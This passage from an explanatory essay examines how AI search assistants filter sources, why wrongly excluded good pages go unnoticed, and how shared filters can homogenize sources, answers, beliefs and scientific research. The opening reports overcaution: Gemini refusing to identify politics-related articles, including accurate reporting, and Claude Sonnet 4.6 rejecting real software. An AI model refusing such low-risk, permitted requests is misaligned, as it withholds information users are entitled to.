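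A tool may miss an article because its search never found it, so a miss doesn't show that the tool rejected the article. Gemini's refusals are clearer evidence of filtering, because it declined to identify some articles when the excerpts seemed to be about politics, even if the publisher allowed its crawler. Google presumably wanted to avoid wrong answers about elections, but the rule also excluded accurate reporting. Asking for a headline and a date carries little political risk, so a narrower rule could have allowed those questions.

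OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the Tow Center without addressing its findings. OpenAI said it had worked with publishers to improve citations and would keep improving its search results, and Microsoft said it respected publishers' robots.txt files. All eight tools have changed greatly since then, so the results show that such errors happen but don't measure how common they are now.

There are few recent cases. One is Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejections of the real OpenClaw software. In another, Grok was deliberately instructed to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. Each was found because someone was looking closely at a single product.

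### Why false exclusions are rarely noticed

Mistakes are easier to notice when a filter accepts a bad source than when it excludes a good one. A user who reads that glue belongs on pizza can share a screenshot, and a shopper who loses money to a fake store knows which link led there. When a filter excludes a good source, the answer still looks normal. Users can notice the omission only if they already know that a better page exists, in which case they might not have needed to ask.

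Publishers are also poorly placed to notice these failures. A local newspaper may see that few readers arrive from chatbots, but it can't tell whether the chatbots rejected its articles, failed to find them or summarized them for people who didn't click through. The *BMJ* learned about Facebook's warning from readers who had seen it. If Facebook had only moved the article lower in people's feeds, the editors might never have known.

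The design of most tests adds to the imbalance. NewsGuard started from partisan websites and false stories, and Podqi counted risky shops. Researchers can use studies like these to find sources that an assistant wrongly accepted, but not an excellent local report on a different subject that it missed. The Tow Center could find missing articles because it started from articles it knew existed.

We can't tell from the public record whether assistants more often accept bad sources (false acceptance) or reject good ones (false exclusion), because we don't know how often people notice each error. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors of each kind, and people notice one false acceptance in 20 but only one false exclusion in 200. The record would contain 50 false acceptances and 5 false exclusions. False acceptances would then make up 91% of the recorded errors but only half of the actual errors.

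A developer who responds only to published failures will keep making the filter stricter. Each newly blocked site prevents an embarrassing answer that journalists could have found, while nobody complains about any good pages lost. To correct for this, the developer can regularly test the assistant with questions answered by pages known to be sound, and trace the step at which each missing page was lost. A page missing from the index needs a different fix from one that the assistant opened and then rejected.

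## What happens when many people rely on the same filter

When a filter wrongly drops a page, everyone who relies on it misses that page. If millions of people use a few assistants, what they read and believe could become less varied, which researchers call *homogenization*. Homogenization can affect sources, answers or beliefs, and each must be measured separately.

| What may narrow | How researchers measure it | In the supplement example |
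|---|---|---|
| Sources | Overlap between the websites that systems cite, and the share of citations going to the largest sites | Every user gets the health agency's page and nobody gets the patient forum |
| Answers | How many different claims appear across many answers, and how evenly | No answer mentions dizziness |
| Beliefs | Surveys, or experiments that record opinions before and after people use an assistant | Nearly everyone thinks the supplement has no side effects |

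The sources assistants cite, the answers they give and the beliefs people form can each become less varied without the others doing so. Two assistants may give the same answer while citing different newspapers, because both newspapers rewrote the same press release. People may also read the same answer and disagree about whether to believe it.

### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose 1,000 people research the same yes-or-no questions, and each independently gets 10% of them wrong. About 100 people will be wrong on a typical question. The chance that at least half are wrong on a given question is far below one in a trillion, so the majority is practically always right. Now suppose they all switch to one filter that is wrong on 5% of questions.

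| | Own research | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each person gets wrong | 10% | 5% |
| Questions most people get wrong | Practically none | 5% |
| Chance that three friends of someone who is wrong are all wrong too | 0.1% | 100% |

Each person makes half as many mistakes, so anyone who only wants an answer should use the filter. But the filter harms everything that depends on comparing answers, such as voting, asking for a second opinion or repeating an experiment. This harm can occur even if only some people use the filter. On a question that the filter gets wrong, a tenth of the people who don't use it are also wrong, so most people will be wrong once about 45% use it.

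The example exaggerates the contrast, since people who do their own research often read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes. The fair comparison is between how many errors people share when they rely on the same filter and how many they share when they do their own research.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared tool can do harm even without an unusual failure. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

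If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking, its first choice might be a different candidate who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when the other firm used a less accurate ranking. When both hold, there is always an algorithm accurate enough that each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither adopted it.

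In a small example, two laboratories each choose one of three supplements to test, worth 3, 2 and 1. Errors in the rankings follow a standard model, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. A laboratory's own ranking puts the best supplement first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the supplement a laboratory tests.

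| | The other laboratory uses its own ranking | The other laboratory uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own ranking | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Uses the shared ranking | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each laboratory does better with the shared ranking, whatever the other does. But when both use it, they average 2.236, only about 0.2% less than the 2.241 they would get from their own rankings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

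This argument applies more readily to researchers choosing projects than to people reading answers. Two laboratories gain little from running the same trial, but a million users can read the same good page without using it up.

That difference matters for another objection, that a shared system shuts out the same people everywhere. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call it "outcome homogenization" when particular people or groups get the same result from many decision-makers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves just as many people unemployed as separate ones would. A candidate who comes second at one firm can be hired by the next.

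Their reply to the objection about exclusion works for jobs but not for web pages. An assistant can show every user the same top five pages, so the page in sixth place may get no readers.

### Whether sources are narrowing

Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results for 243 countries. Google's AI summaries linked to the 1,000 most visited websites significantly more often than its ordinary results did, and to less visited sites significantly less often. The summaries also cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Concentrating on popular sites therefore didn't lead to more credible sources, at least among rated sites.

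The study also shows how quickly one company can change what people see. Google answered about 1% of the Covid queries with an AI summary in 2024 and 66% a year later. The queries were identical, so Google's policy or technology must have changed. Aral and colleagues link the increase to the new US administration's opposition to moderating Covid misinformation, but the timing alone can't establish Google's reasons.

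But different companies' systems can cite very different websites. Huang and colleagues listed the 100 websites that each system cited most across their 11,000 search queries. They measured overlap by dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. GPT-4o-mini with web search had a 25% overlap with ordinary Google results (about 40 shared sites) and a 24% overlap with Google's AI summaries. Google's summaries and ordinary results had a 68% overlap.

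GPT took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference works, compared with about 10% for both Google systems. It took 0.1% from social media and forums, while Google's summaries took 8.5% and its ordinary results 13.4%. GPT users would therefore be much less likely to find the patient forum from the supplement example. Google's summaries might cite the forum but use little of its content, so citation counts overstate the variety in the text.

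Huang and colleagues describe "answer bubbles", in which people who ask the same question get different information because they use different products. People who use the same product can still all get the same information. Someone who compares two products has some chance of noticing an error in one, but most people have little reason to compare.

The systems' effects on tone were more alike. GPT was less tentative when it searched, and tentative words were 60% less common in Google's AI summaries than in GPT's answers from memory. Words expressing certainty also declined, but by less. A confident tone may discourage users from looking further. But some of the lost caution may have been unnecessary. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the answers' tone with that of the cited pages.

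### Whether answers are narrowing

Two answers can use different words for the same claim, so counting different wordings would overstate variety. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the diversity of claims. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompts per topic, and split 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. Software then grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers scored the result with a formula from ecology, where it measures the diversity of species:

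diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*. If four claims about the supplement each make up a quarter of the total, the diversity is 4. If one claim makes up 70% and the other three 10% each, it falls to about 2.6, because the answers mostly repeat one claim. The researchers also adjusted the samples so that a model's score wouldn't depend on what share of its possible claims they had captured.

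Diversity rose over about three years in every model family except Qwen. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, or 18.7% higher. The true gap is at least this large, because the adjustment could only understate the diversity of the search results.

Letting models answer from retrieved pages raised their average score from about 940 to 1,600. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more and so repeat the same material. Developers therefore can't expect larger models alone to solve the problem, but they can do a lot by retrieving varied sources.

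Retrieval helps topics from some countries more than others. Wright and colleagues searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. When they compared the models' claims with Wikipedia, English-language answers reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language edition for topics from five of eight countries. The reverse wasn't true for any country.

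The comparison with search has limits too. Few people read 40 web pages or ask an assistant the same thing in 200 ways, so the figures better measure what a large population could encounter than what one person sees. They also count false claims, so a higher score isn't always an improvement.

It therefore matters which claims disappear. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families for the best solution to climate change, in 64 wordings, 50 times each. They compared each original model with versions that had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions.

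The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for large post-trained models as for the smaller original models. The large post-trained models mentioned social, political and alternative economic approaches less often. When asked about poverty, they similarly mentioned universal basic income more often and landlord reform less often.

Users may have wanted some of this narrowing. Many prompts asked for the "best" solution in one sentence, and a model that always names the same one could simply be consistent. The models also answered without searching. But if a million people ask such a question, a consistent answer can make one policy look like the only serious option.

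### What experiments show about beliefs

Assistants can change what people believe, at least right after they read an answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the share of participants' beliefs that agreed with the AI's position rose by 16.7 percentage points on factual claims and 15.2 points on matters of opinion. If everyone in an evenly divided population read the same answer and agreement with it rose by 16.7 points, the split would become roughly 67 to 33.

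That calculation assumes everyone gets the same answer, but people often ask questions that reflect what they already think. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which Aral and colleagues summarize, people sought and read a narrower range of views with a conversational assistant than with ordinary search. An opinionated assistant that agreed with them tended to reinforce their position. Opinions could therefore become more uniform within each camp while the camps moved further apart.

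AI doesn't always have such an effect. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) studied small groups that discussed politics with AI-suggested messages, and found no significant link between how much individuals used the AI and changes in their opinion diversity. The experiment did not test search.

We can't yet tell from these experiments whether a whole population's beliefs are narrowing. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same subjects for months or years, record which assistants they used, and compare them with similar people who used other sources. Huang and colleagues didn't measure beliefs, so the different citations in their study don't show that users hold different opinions.

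### A research community with one adviser

Scientists are a useful test case because their work leaves a record and depends on people trying different approaches. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities of 100 researchers solving a problem with 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of one decision could depend on the others, just as the right dose in a trial depends on who takes part.

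In each round, a researcher could copy a more successful neighbour, try changing one decision or ask an AI adviser. The adviser covered only ten of the decisions, and for those it recommended the most successful researcher's current choices. Researchers accepted the advice only if it improved their results. The simulation ran 1,000 times for each combination of settings.

The adviser reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% on average. This helped when its ten decisions had little to do with the other ten and researchers consulted it in moderation, because a good solution then worked for nearly everyone. When the two sets of decisions depended heavily on each other, the advice helped little, and frequent use made the final results worse. Communities whose members could explore more decisions themselves often gained at first but lost later, because they settled on a decent solution before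 anyone found a better one.

Fazelpour and colleagues then had the adviser copy a random researcher from the top tenth instead of always copying the best one. This preserved the benefits on separable problems even with heavy use, but didn't help on tightly connected ones. An adviser that recommended the best single change to each researcher's own project did better in most conditions and sometimes slightly increased diversity.

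The personalized adviser had perfect knowledge of each project and of what each change would achieve, which no real assistant has. Researchers in the model also recognized bad advice at once and lost only a round to it, whereas a misleading recommendation in real research can waste years.

### What has happened in science so far

The largest study of real research found a similar conflict between individual and collective benefits. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% fall in the range of topics studied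 and a 22% fall in engagement between scientists.

Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects with plentiful data. Their study covers several generations of AI tools, most of which had nothing to do with choosing sources, so it can't show that AI research assistants have this effect. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) similarly found that papers using AI for data collection and analysis were concentrated in fewer topics than other papers, and were more likely to be retracted.

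However, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be among the top 10% for unusual combinations of knowledge. The range of topics could still be narrower, because a hundred papers can each combine ideas in a new way and all be about the same five diseases.

An AI tool can also increase research on neglected subjects. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins whose structures were unknown. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on those proteins then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation. If scientists go where the data are, a tool that creates data in a neglected area can attract them there.

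Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that language models consistently favoured highly cited papers when they generated references. If researchers used those references, these papers would be cited even more.

But in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite among people using AI search. They studied visits to a large online collection of research papers before and after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began opening books 26.3% more often, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited.

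Researchers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing also became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% lower citation impact. The difference from Algaba and colleagues' result is probably partly due to searching, which can turn up a paper that the model would never have recalled.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused these changes, and early adopters may be unusually curious readers. Their data end in June 2024, before deep research products existed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined about 2.5 million papers published from 2015 to 2025, mostly for changes in language, and concluded that the overall effect on science was still limited.

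### The case for worrying less

People relied on a few shared filters long before AI assistants. Newspapers and broadcasters decided which subjects millions of people would discuss, and search engines then sent most of their users to the same first page of results. In Huang and colleagues' data, Wikipedia appeared in ordinary Google results for 81% of queries, while GPT with search cited it for 49% and Google's AI summaries for 28%. Ordinary results contain more links, which gives Wikipedia more chances to appear. Even so, claims that AI concentrates attention should be judged against how concentrated it was under these earlier filters.

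Some assistants also search widely. In tests by Ceron and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieved about seven times as many different websites as GPT-5.4 on factual questions. An assistant can read sources that busy people wouldn't open, such as a thesis or a foreign register, so it could widen what people learn even while most of its citations go to large sites.

Convergence can also be good. If everyone stopped believing the retracted supplement trial, opinion would become less diverse and more accurate. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI reduced participants' conspiracy beliefs by countering them with reasons and evidence in dialogue. Peter and colleagues, who worry about narrowing, agree that variety for its own sake shouldn't be the goal, because it could bring back harmful material that training had removed.

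These are good reasons not to treat every fall in variety as a loss. But shared error is still a problem, because people who agree on a false answer feel just as certain as people who agree on a true one. It is important that someone can still discover the mistake. A patient's report of dizziness adds little to the diversity of claims, but it may be the only sign that the accepted answer is incomplete.

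### Remedies and their costs

Aral and colleagues recommend quotas that would make AI search use a wider range of reliable sources. An assistant could also widen the range by choosing at random among sources of similar quality, as the second adviser in the simulation did. Suppose 1,000 users ask a question for which the best source is right 95% of the time and four others are right 93% of the time. If the assistant sends everyone to the best source, an error there reaches all 1,000 people. Sending 200 people to each of the five sources lowers average reliability to 93.4%, but an error in any one of them reaches only 200 people, and the other sources may expose it.

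Losing 1.6 percentage points may be worthwhile for a disputed question about diet, but not for the maximum safe dose of a drug. The gain also disappears if all five sources copied the same press release. A quota based on the number of websites would count those copies as different sources, so developers should count separate origins instead.

An assistant can instead give everyone the best-supported answer and add a minority view with its evidence. Aral and colleagues suggest marking contested claims with a badge, but a badge alone could make the seller's blog look like one side of a scientific debate. A sentence such as "One small trial found a benefit in people with hypertension" is more useful because the reader can see how much support the view has. Adding minority views makes the answer longer and creates some risk of false balance, which the assistant can limit by leaving out views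 that rest only on withdrawn or copied evidence.

Competition between assistants protects people only to the extent that the assistants make different mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 people divide equally among three assistants, each wrong on 5% of questions. If the errors are independent, most people will get a wrong answer to the same question about 0.7% of the time, compared with 5% if everyone used one assistant. If all three share four-fifths of their errors, the figure is about 4%, which is little better than having one assistant. Models with strong source preferences largely agree with one another, so the second case may be more realistic, although Huang and colleagues' results show that products can still cite different sites.

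Hedden and Raghavan point out that one system could also combine several algorithms and perform at least as well as they would separately. A research assistant could run independent searches with several models and then investigate their disagreements. This would cost several times as much to run, and one company would still control how the results are combined. Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether such combinations are practical.

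Specialized models are another possibility. In Peter and colleagues' tests, ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, kept more of the original variety than general models did, but it still favoured some solutions and neglected others. Somebody would have to check each specialized model for its own gaps, and small developers may not have the money for this.

Personal settings would make sources differ between users, but wouldn't necessarily give each user a variety of sources. Some products already let people restrict or prefer sources. If believers in the supplement choose sites that praise it and sceptics choose sites that mock it, the population will cite more websites while each person sees fewer opposing arguments. Sharma and colleagues' experiments suggest that an assistant that agrees with its user can make this worse. The simulation can't show how serious the danger is, because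 the simulated researchers had no prior beliefs for the adviser to agree with.

The successful personalized adviser in that simulation adapted to each researcher's project, not to the researcher's opinions. A research assistant can do something similar by looking for trials in people of the user's age who take the same medication, whether or not the user hopes the supplement works.
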